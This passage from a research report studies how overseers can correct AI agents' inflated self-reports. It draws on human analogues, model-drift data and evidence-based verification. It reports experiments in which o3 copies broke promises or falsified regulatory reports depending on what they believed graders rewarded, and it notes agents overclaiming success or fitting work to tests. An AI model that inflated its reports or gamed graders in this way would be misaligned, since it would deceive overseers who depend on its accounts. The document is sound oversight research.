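Models also overstate their success when nobody mentions a payoff, as the controlled tests showed, and gpt-oss-120b was about 10 points overconfident before it entered the game. Training is one likely cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions are worse calibrated than their base models. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to describe themselves consistently, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration further. Neither finding shows that models overstate their success to gain something, since training could also have made them worse at judging their own answers.

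Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly whether models act on what they think earns a reward. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents about the grader, the program that scores a model's work during training. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at any cost.

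Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a coding task, which it would fail if it kept the promise.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents: grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The effect of the documents grew from 16 to 78 points over the training run. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. Later versions of the model also followed the grader's supposed preferences more on neutral choices of coding style, although the increase was unclear on some kinds of task.

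Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, the model from the Confidence Game. When they switched the grader's supposed preference on one point of coding style, the model's use of that style changed by 33 percentage points on average. In a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, it changed by 86 points.

These tests measured broken promises, false records and coding style, not stated confidence, and the o3 versions tested were not the released model. Still, they make it plausible that a model would inflate its self-reports even when the prompt offers no payoff, if training had taught it that graders prefer confident claims of success. The low rate of 9% suggests that the same sensitivity to graders could make a model more honest when it believes they reward honesty.

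The researchers used documents partly because a model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. That concern applies to both October experiments, because their payoffs were in the prompt.

### Telling a model about its own record

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they tell a model its own discount factor and measure how its reports change. The closest evidence comes from a comparison of prompts in the Confidence Game. In one version, Arghal and colleagues added that the user updates her beliefs rationally, which implies that she won't simply trust a high report. The rate of exaggeration changed by only half a percentage point, with an interval of about five points either way. But the prompt didn't specify the size of the correction, so the model would have had to work out how skeptical the user would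 be.

Other researchers have shown models their own track records without offering any gain from a higher report. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chances of success on 93 software tasks before attempting them. They then repeated the test, giving each model a short summary of its results on the other tasks, including its success rate and average stated confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.107 to 0.062, and the mean Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169. If each model had given its success rate as the estimate for every task, the mean Brier score would have been about 0.165. The summary therefore seems to have corrected the overall level of the estimates without adding much information about individual tasks.

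Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, had four models answer 50 questions under a proper scoring rule. They showed each model its scores, along with a label such as "OVERCONFIDENT", before it answered new questions. This record and an instruction to reason step by step together lowered the average expected calibration error from 0.311 to 0.130. The instruction alone lowered it to 0.166 and the record alone to 0.279, so most of the improvement came from the instruction to reason.

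An overseer who shows a model its record should re-estimate the discount factor afterward, to avoid correcting the same error twice. In Fradkin and Krishnan's first test, GPT-5.2 estimated a 63% chance of success on average and succeeded 81% of the time, which gives a factor of 1.28. If seeing this record led the model to report 81%, the old factor would raise that to an impossible 103%.

An experiment on announced discounts would have to vary the discount factor and the payoff separately. Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 60% and is told that the overseer will multiply its report by 0.7. It should still report 60% if it reports honestly, but 86% if it adjusts its report to make the corrected figure 60%.

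## How people have responded to known corrections

People have worked under announced corrections for decades. British planners know that the government will add a percentage to their cost estimates, and job applicants may know that a personality test includes questions meant to catch flattering answers. In laboratory games, advisers know that listeners can see why an adviser might mislead them. All these people gain from a favorable report, unlike the tournament forecasters described earlier, whom organizers scored for accuracy.

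### Uplifts for optimistic cost estimates

When British public bodies seek funding for projects such as roads or IT systems, they usually underestimate the cost. Since 2003 the Treasury has told appraisers to add a percentage, called an optimism-bias uplift, to these estimates. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* offers standard percentages for appraisers who lack better data on similar projects. *The Green Book (2026)* still requires an explicit adjustment, which raises expected costs and durations and lowers expected benefits.

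The first percentages came from Mott MacDonald (2002), an engineering consultancy that reviewed 50 large public projects for the Treasury. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that the projects cost 38% more than estimated on average. The consultancy gave its percentages as wide ranges, such as 4% to 51% for buildings and 10% to 200% for IT systems.

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, which Flyvbjerg wrote with the consultancy COWI in 2004, gave transport planners more precise figures. He grouped past projects by type and calculated the uplift that would have kept a given share of them within budget. For a motorway estimated at £100 million, a planner would budget £115 million if willing to accept a 50% chance of an overrun, or £132 million if willing to accept only a 20% chance.

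A later revision, the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, recalculated the overruns from far more projects. These are the figures for the point of final approval:

| | 2004: enough for 50% of projects | 2004: enough for 80% | Revision: enough for 50% | Revision: enough for 80% | Revision: mean overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
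| Roads | 15% | 32% | 16% | 47% | 22% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 19% | 60% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 20% | 62% | 28% |

The typical rail overrun halved in the revision, probably because the sample changed, so the fall doesn't show that planners became more careful. The revision used 355 rail projects instead of 46. The 355 date from 1964 to 2011, and only 18 were British.

The median overrun for IT projects was zero, but a minority went so badly wrong that the mean was 42%. Adding 42% to every estimate would therefore be too much for most projects and far too little for the worst. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) reviewed the revision for the department in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* and compared the new figures with those in use. For IT projects at the earliest stage, the department still recommended adding 200%, while the new data gave 69%. The reviewers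 suspected that the 200% "may not be accurate anymore (or perhaps never was)".

### Lowering the uplift in return for evidence

Planners often argue that their own project deserves a smaller uplift because they have managed its risks. Flyvbjerg answered that optimism had stayed high for 70 years, so the standard uplifts should come down only when audits of finished projects show that estimates have improved.

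He allowed exceptions for single projects, to avoid counting the same risk twice. Suppose a team estimates a road at £100 million, then finds £10 million of likely missed costs in a risk workshop and raises the estimate to £110 million. The standard 15% uplift would bring the budget to £126.5 million. But if the £10 million is part of the shortfall that the uplift was meant to cover, the right total is still £115 million, and an uplift of about 4.5% is enough.

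The team has to document that the risks are already in its budget. Flyvbjerg suggests, for example, showing that the estimated cost per mile is higher than in earlier projects of the same kind. A higher estimate is harder to fake than an assurance because it makes the project less attractive to the people who approve it.

The department's existing guidance combined a discount with evidence in a similar way. For roads, De Reyck and colleagues list uplifts of 44% at the first outline, 15% at the second and 3% at final approval. By final approval, the project team has usually simulated the project's risks, and the 3% applies to the simulation's average cost. The revision's 22% applies to the bare estimate, which includes no allowance for risk. The two methods give the same budget if the simulation adds about 18% to the bare estimate. De Reyck and colleagues point out that either method can work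 as long as appraisers apply each percentage to the kind of estimate it came from.

For projects under way, Flyvbjerg proposed reducing the uplift in proportion to spending, so that a project that has spent 40% of its budget keeps 60% of its uplift. The rule is crude, but it prevents a planner's optimism from affecting the estimate of how much risk remains.

### Whether planners changed their estimates

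A planner who expects a 15% uplift can cancel it by lowering the estimate by 13%. Park cites this worry from earlier work and reports that Flyvbjerg thought learning from past projects would help little where planners understate costs on purpose. But the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped originate the method, told Park that it should work against deliberate bias too, because it bases the estimate on past results instead of the planner's judgment.

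Kahneman's argument applies to a forecast based on something the planner can't easily alter, such as the average cost per mile of past roads. It applies less well to an uplift, because an uplift multiplies the planner's own estimate, which the planner can alter.

Park compared budgets with final costs for 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after 2003. The average overrun was 5%, compared with the 38% Mott MacDonald found for earlier projects. But the earlier group covered many kinds of public project, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads. Park also left out canceled or unfinished projects.

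A second comparison used 68 American projects whose planners had simulated risks but added no uplift based on past projects. They had set budgets meant to be enough 70% of the time, but 53% of the projects stayed within them. The British planners had aimed for 50% and achieved 62%.

These results suggest that the corrected budgets were about right on average. They can't show whether planners' own estimates changed, because Park's budgets already include the allowances for risk. A 5% overrun could mean that planners estimated as before and the uplift covered most of the gap, that they became more careful, or that they became more optimistic while other allowances grew.

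A rough calculation suggests no change. If every road budget included exactly the 15% uplift, Park's average road overrun of 4.7% would put final costs about 20% above the bare estimates, the same figure the revision found for 202 British roads. However, Park doesn't report how much allowance each budget included, and the revision doesn't separate roads approved before 2003 from later ones.

The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* has the same limitation. It reports that rail costs exceeded estimates that included uplifts and contingencies by only 7% on average. De Reyck and colleagues asked for the method's predictions to be tested against final costs since 2004, and for the overruns to be checked for a trend. To detect a response to the uplift, such a test would need bare estimates for similar projects from before and after 2003.

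A known uplift can also change how much project teams spend. Flyvbjerg warned that teams tend to spend whatever budget they have, and recommended making local authorities pay part of any overrun. In Park's sample the median project finished about 5% under budget, so many teams did not spend their whole budget, though they might have spent less without the uplift.

The uplift did little to make individual budgets more accurate. British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. A uniform correction can also block good projects. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Correcting the cost estimates based on past overruns would have stopped some worthwhile projects as well as some that lost money, and would not have improved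 the overall economic return.

### Correcting personality tests for flattering answers

Job applicants have an obvious reason to describe themselves favorably on an employer's personality questionnaire. Many questionnaires therefore include statements that sound admirable but are rarely true of anyone, such as "I have never been late for an appointment." An applicant who agrees with many of them is probably exaggerating elsewhere too, so the scorer lowers the applicant's other results. This is like applying a separate discount factor to each person, except that the scorer infers the bias from the answers instead of from past outcomes.

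*Correcting the 16PF for Faking* (Christiansen, Goffin and colleagues, 1994) tested such a correction on a widely used personality questionnaire. The correction made little difference to how well the scores predicted job performance, but it would have changed which applicants an employer hired. *Role of Social Desirability in Personality Testing for Personnel Selection* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss, 1996) combined the results of many studies. It found that scales designed to detect flattering answers did not predict job performance, and that personality scores predicted it about equally well after the influence of those scales was removed.

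Both findings follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a personality score has a correlation of r with job performance and s with the flattery scale, and the flattery scale has a correlation of t with performance. Subtracting the part of the score that the flattery scale predicts changes r to

(r − s × t) / √(1 − s²)

With r at 0.25, s at 0.3 and t at zero, the correction raises the correlation only to 0.26. But if the scores follow bell curves and the employer hires the top 10%, the correction replaces about a fifth of the people hired. The new group is barely better than the old one, though the change matters a great deal to the applicants who lose a job.

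The correction can do harm, because the flattery scale may measure real traits. A very reliable person can truthfully agree that they are never late, and the scorer then lowers their score because of that true answer. Ones and colleagues found that people who score high on these scales tend to be more conscientious and emotionally stable. If t were 0.1 in the example, the correction would lower the correlation from 0.25 to 0.23.

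AI agents that overclaim often report that they checked thoroughly, so an overseer could make the same mistake by discounting every such report, including those from agents that did check everything.

Both groups of researchers studied whether the correction improved prediction. They did not compare applicants who knew about it with applicants who didn't, so their results provide little evidence about whether people exaggerate more when they know about a correction.

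### Advisers with a known bias

In a laboratory game, experimenters can control what an adviser knows and gains. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh had 80 students play consultants and clients. One of two projects, A or B, would pay the client $10 and the other would pay nothing, and the consultant knew which. The client could follow the consultant's recommendation or take a sure payment, which was equally likely to be any amount from zero to $10. The consultant earned money only if the client chose a project.

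In one version, the consultant earned $8 for either project. In another, everyone knew that the consultant earned $10 for A and $5 for B. In a third, each consultant was equally likely to have either pay scheme, and the client didn't know which one applied. The table shows behavior in the last five of ten rounds. A false recommendation of A is one made when B was better.

| Consultant's pay | False recommendations of A | False recommendations of B | Clients accepted A | Clients accepted B |
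|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, and the client knew | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Higher for A, and the client knew | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Higher for A, but the client was unsure | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Equal, but the client was unsure | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |

The last two rows have the same acceptance rates because the client couldn't tell those consultants apart.

When clients knew about the bias, they discounted recommendations of A too heavily. Such a recommendation was right 68% of the time, so it was worth $6.80 on average. To earn the most, clients should have accepted it whenever the sure payment was lower, which would have been 68% of the time. They accepted only 45% of the time, which is less often than they should have picked a project with no advice at all (50%). Dislike of risk may explain part of the gap.

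Uncertainty about the bias led even consultants with no reason to prefer A or B to mislead their clients. Because clients distrusted recommendations of A, these consultants falsely recommended B in about half of the cases where A was better, and did so more often as the rounds went on. As a result, recommendations of A and B were equally reliable, right about 66% of the time, but clients still trusted recommendations of B more.

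Similarly, if an overseer suspects every report of 100%, an agent that is certain of its work might report 90% because the overseer finds that more believable. A report of 90% would then no longer mean what it used to.

Imperfect discounting also cost the clients money. Over four rounds, one from each version of the game, they earned $27.42 on average. They would have earned $30.06 with the best response to the consultants' actual behavior, and $37.50 if the advice had been honest. A client who ignored all advice, but took a project at random whenever the sure payment was below $5, could have expected about $25. Even a perfect correction would therefore have recovered only about 40% of what honest advice would have added, because the false recommendations had removed the rest of the information.

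(The fourth version made project A worth more to the client. Consultants with equal pay then falsely recommended A in 62% of the cases where B was better, because clients already leaned toward it. An agent might likewise report the result its user hopes for, even if it gains the same from any accepted answer.)

Only four independent groups played the game, and all of them played the four versions in the order described, so some of the increase in false recommendations under uncertainty may come from practice. Chung and Harbaugh contrast their results with an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in which listeners discounted a disclosed bias too little and advisers misled them more after disclosing it. Cain and colleagues suggested that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate. Whether people discount too much or too little evidently depends on the setting.

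### Exaggeration that grew with repetition

Minozzi and Woon studied a game in which two senders, each with private preferences, sent messages at the same time to one receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more over time, and communication broke down. Even so, equilibrium models predicted their behavior poorly.

The senders did not calculate as carefully as the reporters in those models. They seemed to know they had to exaggerate, but they adjusted less to their own information and to their opponents' past behavior than the best strategy required. The language model in the Confidence Game also exaggerated less than it could have.

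This makes it hard to set a correction. A correction calculated from theory, assuming that reporters exaggerate as much as is in their interest, would be too large, and one measured in early rounds would soon be too small.

### Differences between these people and AI agents

| | What the reporter knew about the correction | What a favorable report could gain | Whether anyone checked the outcome |
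|---|---|---|---|
| British planners | The published uplift for each type of project | Approval and funding | Yes, but often years later |
| Job applicants | Perhaps that the test had a flattery scale, but rarely how it changed their scores | A job | Employers could judge the work of people they hired, but not most individual answers |
| Consultants in Chung and Harbaugh's game | Whether the client knew how they were paid | $5 to $10 in a round | The client saw the result at once, but never met the same consultant again in that version |

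Distortion was clearest in the games, where reporters could work out how much they would gain from a false report and faced no consequences later. Planners knew the correction most exactly, but nobody has published the unadjusted estimates needed to see how they used that knowledge. The three cases differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show which condition matters most.

Several features of the human cases don't apply to AI models. One is that people vary widely in their willingness to lie. Of the 40 consultants, 7 lied at least 80% of the time when lying benefited them, and 8 did so less than 20% of the time. In a large group these differences partly average out. But copies of one model share the same tendencies, so if one learns to inflate its reports, the others probably will too.

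The students also learned from one round to the next. A deployed model without memory between tasks can't do this, although it may already have learned to exaggerate in training, where the overseer couldn't watch it happen. A planner also has a career to protect and an employer that can be made to share the cost of an overrun, and a model has no obvious equivalent of either.

Other differences favor the overseer of AI agents. The final cost of a railway may not be known for a decade, and an applicant's opinion of their own character may never be tested. But when an agent says it has fixed a program, it is describing existing work, which the overseer can often check the same day.

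## What happens to a correction when the model changes

An overseer who can check work the same day can learn a correction quickly, but the model may be replaced before the correction has been useful enough to justify the effort. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. The firm also reports, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), that Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18.

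Drift is a change over time in the relation between a model's reports and the outcomes. A new model is only one possible cause.

### Changes in the tasks, the setup and the model

A change in the mix of tasks can cause drift even if the model and prompt stay the same. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that a model's overconfidence varied by task. It was worst where a model stated high confidence although its internal word probabilities showed real uncertainty. MARGIN's tests covered only changes of task because Armstrong kept the models fixed.

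Drift can also come from the prompt or the surrounding software. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared different ways of asking for a confidence figure, such as on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10, and found that larger models gave more consistent answers. A new wording can also leave the overseer without a number to correct. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, the small model Phi-4-mini gave a readable confidence figure only about 76% of the time after one rewording.

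A new version of a model may differ from the old one in its success rate, its stated confidence or both. To measure the effect of the model change alone, the overseer has to give both versions the same tasks with the same prompt. If the overseer also rewrites the prompt to suit the new model, they can still learn a new correction, but they won't know which change made it necessary.

### Confidence from one version to the next

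In an early case, reported in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions before post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. They matched much less closely afterward.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared successive models from three companies. Each model judged whether each of 2,700 texts was faithful to its source, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao ran the test with a plain prompt and with one that warned the model that it had been overconfident and told it to argue both sides before deciding. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

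| | Plain prompt | Warning and debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 |

With the plain prompt, the error rose in four of the six updates and fell in two. These changes were hard to detect from accuracy, which stayed between about 81% and 83% for every model. The prompt mattered about as much as the version, and its effect did not reliably persist across versions. An overseer who used the warning with Sonnet 4.5 and then upgraded to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen the error more than double, from 3.3 to 8.1. With the plain prompt, the same upgrade raised the error by about one point.

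These models are now several releases old, and they were judging texts written by others, not their own work. The calibration error also gives only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an overseer can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower a discount factor.

An update can also remove the information that a correction uses. Hsiao notes that outside users could get word probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but not from Gemini 3.0 Pro or 3.1 Pro. A recalibration map built on those probabilities would have had no input after the upgrade.

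Newer versions also do not improve steadily at related tasks. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested how well three successive 70-billion-parameter Llama models reproduced relationships between survey answers. The two older models got the direction of the relationship right for 13 of 14 pairs of questions, and the newest got it right for 10. The sample is tiny, but the result gives no reason to assume that an update helps.

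A more capable version of a model may also write less complete reports. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on a broad index of ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But it scored 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about code, where it was more likely to omit key facts. Applying a discount factor to a report cannot restore facts that the model left out.

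### How often current models guess

For the newest models, the best comparable evidence concerns factual questions. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls this the hallucination rate and defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

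In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong.

| Model and effort setting | Earlier questions | Revised questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 92% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | — | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | — | 50% |
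| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | — | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | — | 4% |

The rate has both fallen and risen across OpenAI's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that it fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, and it rose from 50% to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At Google, it fell from 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (reported by the news site The Decoder) to 15% for Argon on the earlier questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) then found that it rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon on the revised questions.

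Only figures in the same column are comparable, because a model's measured rate can depend on the questions. Argon's fell by 11 points when the questions changed, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. The rate can also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. Carbon guessed nearly three times as often at high effort as at medium. The models not made by Google ran at maximum effort, so the setting may explain some of the difference between them and Google's models.

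These rates describe only the questions a model failed to answer correctly and involve no stated confidence, so they are not discount factors. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, answered 79% of the revised questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is right answers minus wrong ones. It therefore got about 12% wrong, and its guessing rate was about 57%. Carbon, at high effort, got 58% right and about 5% wrong. Fable's guessing rate was about five times Carbon's, but when the models gave a full answer, Fable was right about 87% of the time and Carbon about 93%.

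By the same arithmetic, an old correction can penalize a model that has become more honest. On the earlier questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was about 59% and GPT-6 Astra's was 63%. Given their guessing rates, Sol's full answers were right about 61% of the time and Astra's 77%. An overseer who kept using Sol's figure would have underestimated the reliability of Astra's full answers by 16 percentage points.

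### The number of outcomes needed to relearn

To estimate a success rate p to within w, with 95% confidence, an overseer needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ w²

checked outcomes. For a success rate of 60%, that is about 370 outcomes to get within 5 points and 92 to get within 10. A table with three confidence bands needs roughly three times as many. An overseer who switched to each of Google's four recent models on release would have had about 16 days with each. Reaching the 5-point margin in that time takes 23 checks a day, and the 10-point margin takes about 6.

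A running average starts adapting to a new model at once, but the old model's results continue to affect it for some time. With MARGIN's update rate of 4%, those results still have 36% of the weight after 25 outcomes from the new model and 13% after 50. If the success rate rises from 60% to 80%, the average is about 73% after 25 outcomes and 77% after 50.

The loss from this delay depends on whether the model became better or worse. With the earlier losses of 1 unit for a check and 4 for an accepted failure, accepting work unchecked is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 75%. If a new version raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, the running average takes about 34 outcomes to pass 75%. Until then, the overseer loses 1 unit by checking each task instead of an average of 0.8 by accepting it, which wastes about 7 units in total.

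If the rate instead falls from 80% to 60%, only eight outcomes are enough to bring the average below 75%. But the overseer had been accepting this model's work unchecked, so it sees no outcomes. It now loses 1.6 units on average per accepted task instead of 1, and this continues for as long as it trusts the old figure. Auditing a random tenth of the accepted tasks would produce eight outcomes in about 80 tasks, by which time the overseer would have lost about 43 units. An overseer therefore most needs to audit some of the work of models it trusts, even though those audits seem the least necessary.

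### Using the old model's record

The simplest response to a new release is to discard the old correction. If the overseer then uses reports uncorrected until new outcomes arrive, the first reports will probably be too high, as they were during MARGIN's slow start. MARGIN doesn't use one model's history to correct another, so it would treat a new version as a model with no record.

A better starting point is the old correction, held with less confidence. The blending rule for human forecasters gives a way to set that confidence. If success rates typically change by t between versions, the old model's whole record counts as at most about 0.25/t² outcomes from the new one.

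Artificial Analysis' September tests give a rough value for t. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores rose from 37% to 56% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and from 54% to 62% on questions about code. They fell from 72% to 68% on DeepSWE, which tests software engineering. The typical change was about 12 points, so the old record counts as about 17 outcomes. The new model's own results should get equal weight after 17 checks and about 85% of the weight after 100.

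This estimate rests on one update and three tests, and assumes that stated confidence stayed the same. An overseer should also borrow separately for each kind of task, because the scores moved in different directions. If confidence stayed the same, the discount factor for command-line work would have had to rise by half, and the factor for DeepSWE to fall by about 6%.

Another option is methods that don't fit a correction to past outcomes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that such methods suit rapidly changing model versions. They don't need refitting when the model changes, but they can't remove a bias that can only be found by checking outcomes.

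### A fixed test on release day

Before trusting a new version, an overseer can collect outcomes by running it on tasks with known answers. Running the old version on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. If both versions attempt the same 100 tasks and their results differ on 20, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. If each version instead had a separate random set of 100 tasks and succeeded about 60% of the time, the standard error would be about 7 points.

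The test set will rarely match everyday work, so the change between versions is more useful than the success rate itself. If success on the test falls from 70% to 60%, the log-odds fall by 0.44. Applying the same fall to routine work with a 90% success rate gives about 85%. This assumes that the update affects both kinds of task similarly. The mixed results for GPT-6 Astra make that doubtful, so the overseer should treat the estimate as a starting point.

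Developers may also train on published questions, which would make a new model look better than it is. This seems to have made little difference in Artificial Analysis' revised test, where average scores on public and private questions differed by 0.2 points across 86 models.

A developer's own figures are a weaker substitute. Fortune (2026) reported that on launch day OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its announcement, from 4.2% to 2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said the fixes gave its best estimate of the available model's performance. Within about three hours, Astra's apparent improvement over Sol had grown from roughly threefold to nearly fivefold.

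### When to refit

Hospitals have dealt with drift for longer, because they use statistical models for years at a time to predict patients' risks. Davis and colleagues (2017) trained several models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals and followed their predictions over nine years (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*). The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk.

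When the ranking stays accurate and only the level drifts, an overseer can re-estimate the shift in a Platt curve and keep the old slope, which takes fewer outcomes than refitting both. In the hospital study, however, the models stayed fixed while the patients and their care changed. A new AI model can change the ranking suddenly, so an overseer should check that the ranking is still accurate before keeping the old slope.

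Refitting too soon also does harm. After 50 outcomes, the new estimate has a standard error of up to seven points. If the old correction is off by less than the standard error, replacing it will usually make the reports less accurate. Blending the old correction with the new estimate is safer.

### Drift alarms and unannounced changes

A drift alarm compares recent outcomes with what the corrected reports predicted. For example, if 50 reports have an average corrected value of 60%, about 30 of the tasks should succeed. An overseer could raise an alarm at 23 or fewer successes, or at 37 or more. With no drift, this gives a false alarm in about 6% of batches of 50. If the true rate has risen to 80%, the alarm goes off 89% of the time. If it has risen only to 70%, the alarm goes off about a third of the time. Alarms based on a few dozen outcomes therefore catch large changes but miss many moderate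 ones.

Alarms matter most when a provider changes a model without notice. Because the name stays the same, the overseer has no reason to reset the correction or run a release-day test, and a running average mixes the old and new results. The provider may keep the same weights but alter hidden instructions, effort settings or hosting. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, the choice of host alone affected how many defects a model missed.

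If a provider offers dated versions of a model, an overseer can request one and choose when to move to the next. Otherwise, the overseer can run a small fixed set of tasks every day and watch for changes in the agent's stated confidence, without checking the work. If stated confidence on similar tasks has a standard deviation of 10 points, about 15 reports are enough to estimate its average to within 5 points, whereas estimating the success rate that precisely takes 370 checked outcomes. But a model can become less reliable while its stated confidence stays the same, and the overseer can detect that only by checking outcomes.

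## Evidence on asking for proof instead of adjusting the claim

An overseer who has to check outcomes anyway could stop correcting reports and accept only claims with proof. Economists have worked out when demanding proof makes reporters reveal what they know, and recent experiments show how well several kinds of proof work for AI agents.

### Silence as bad news

In the cheap-talk models described earlier, a reporter can say anything. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) studied reporters who can stay silent but can't lie, such as a seller who can show a buyer an inspection certificate. If proof is free and readers treat silence as bad news, such reporters reveal nearly everything.

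Suppose an agent has run a trusted set of tests, and its program is equally likely to pass any share of them from 0 to 100%. The agent can show the result or say nothing. If the overseer assumed that silence meant a 50% pass rate, every agent with a better result would show it. The silent agents would then average 25%, so those above 25% would show their results too, and this would continue until the overseer read silence as 0%. Economists call this unraveling, and it requires neither a penalty for lying nor a record of past outcomes.

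Unraveling stops early if proving a result takes effort. If the effort is worthwhile to an agent only when it raises the overseer's belief by at least 10 points, agents below 20% stay silent, and the overseer should read silence as 10%.

Disclosure also stops early if some agents have no test results to show. Suppose a quarter of the tasks have no tests, the overseer can't tell which ones, and the quality of work on them varies as much as on the rest. Agents with results below 33% can then stay silent and pass for agents that have none, and the work of all the silent agents averages 33%. An overseer can prevent this by deciding before the work starts which tasks need a test result.

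### Experiments with provable claims

In a laboratory study, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough when senders disclosed nothing. An overseer can avoid this mistake with a fixed rule, such as treating a missing test result as a failed test.

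A reader can often check only part of a claim. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) describes an experiment in which each sender had two numbers from 1 to 9. The receiver wanted to accept only if the numbers added up to at least 11, but the sender wanted the receiver to accept regardless. The sender made a claim about both numbers, and the receiver then saw one of them. In one version the receiver chose which number to see, and in the other the sender chose.

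Unraveling can't happen here, because the sender can't prove both numbers. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, the sender is accepted if either number is at least 7. This rule accepts 33 of the 36 good pairs and 12 of the 45 bad ones, so the receiver is wrong 19% of the time. If the receiver rejected everyone, it would be wrong 44% of the time.

Senders who chose the evidence usually showed their stronger number, and in both versions senders usually exaggerated the weaker one. Letting the sender choose didn't noticeably hurt receivers, who earned about the same in both versions, though less than they could have. Against these senders, receivers would have earned the most by using the claim as well as the evidence, because some senders with bad numbers admitted it. An overseer who demands proof should still read the report, since an agent may admit a failure that its evidence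 would not reveal.

### How far the agent controls the evidence

The theory assumes that reporters can't forge their proof. For AI agents, this depends on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What the agent controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its own explanation | Everything | It may describe work that doesn't exist |
| Tests it wrote | What they cover and what counts as a pass | They may share the agent's misunderstandings |
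| The overseer's tests, which the agent can run | How closely it fits the work to them | The work may do what the tests check and little else |
| Logs kept by the surrounding software | Its actions, but not the record of them | They are long, and may not establish whether the result is right |
| Hidden tests run by others | Only the work itself | Someone has to write them, and they cover only what that person thought of |

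A confident explanation can mislead even a reader who has better evidence. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes a study by Laksh Advani in which AI judges looked for false claims of success. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.65 on one benchmark or 0.54 on another. The judges relied on surface signs, such as confident closing language or the number of actions, instead of checking what had changed.

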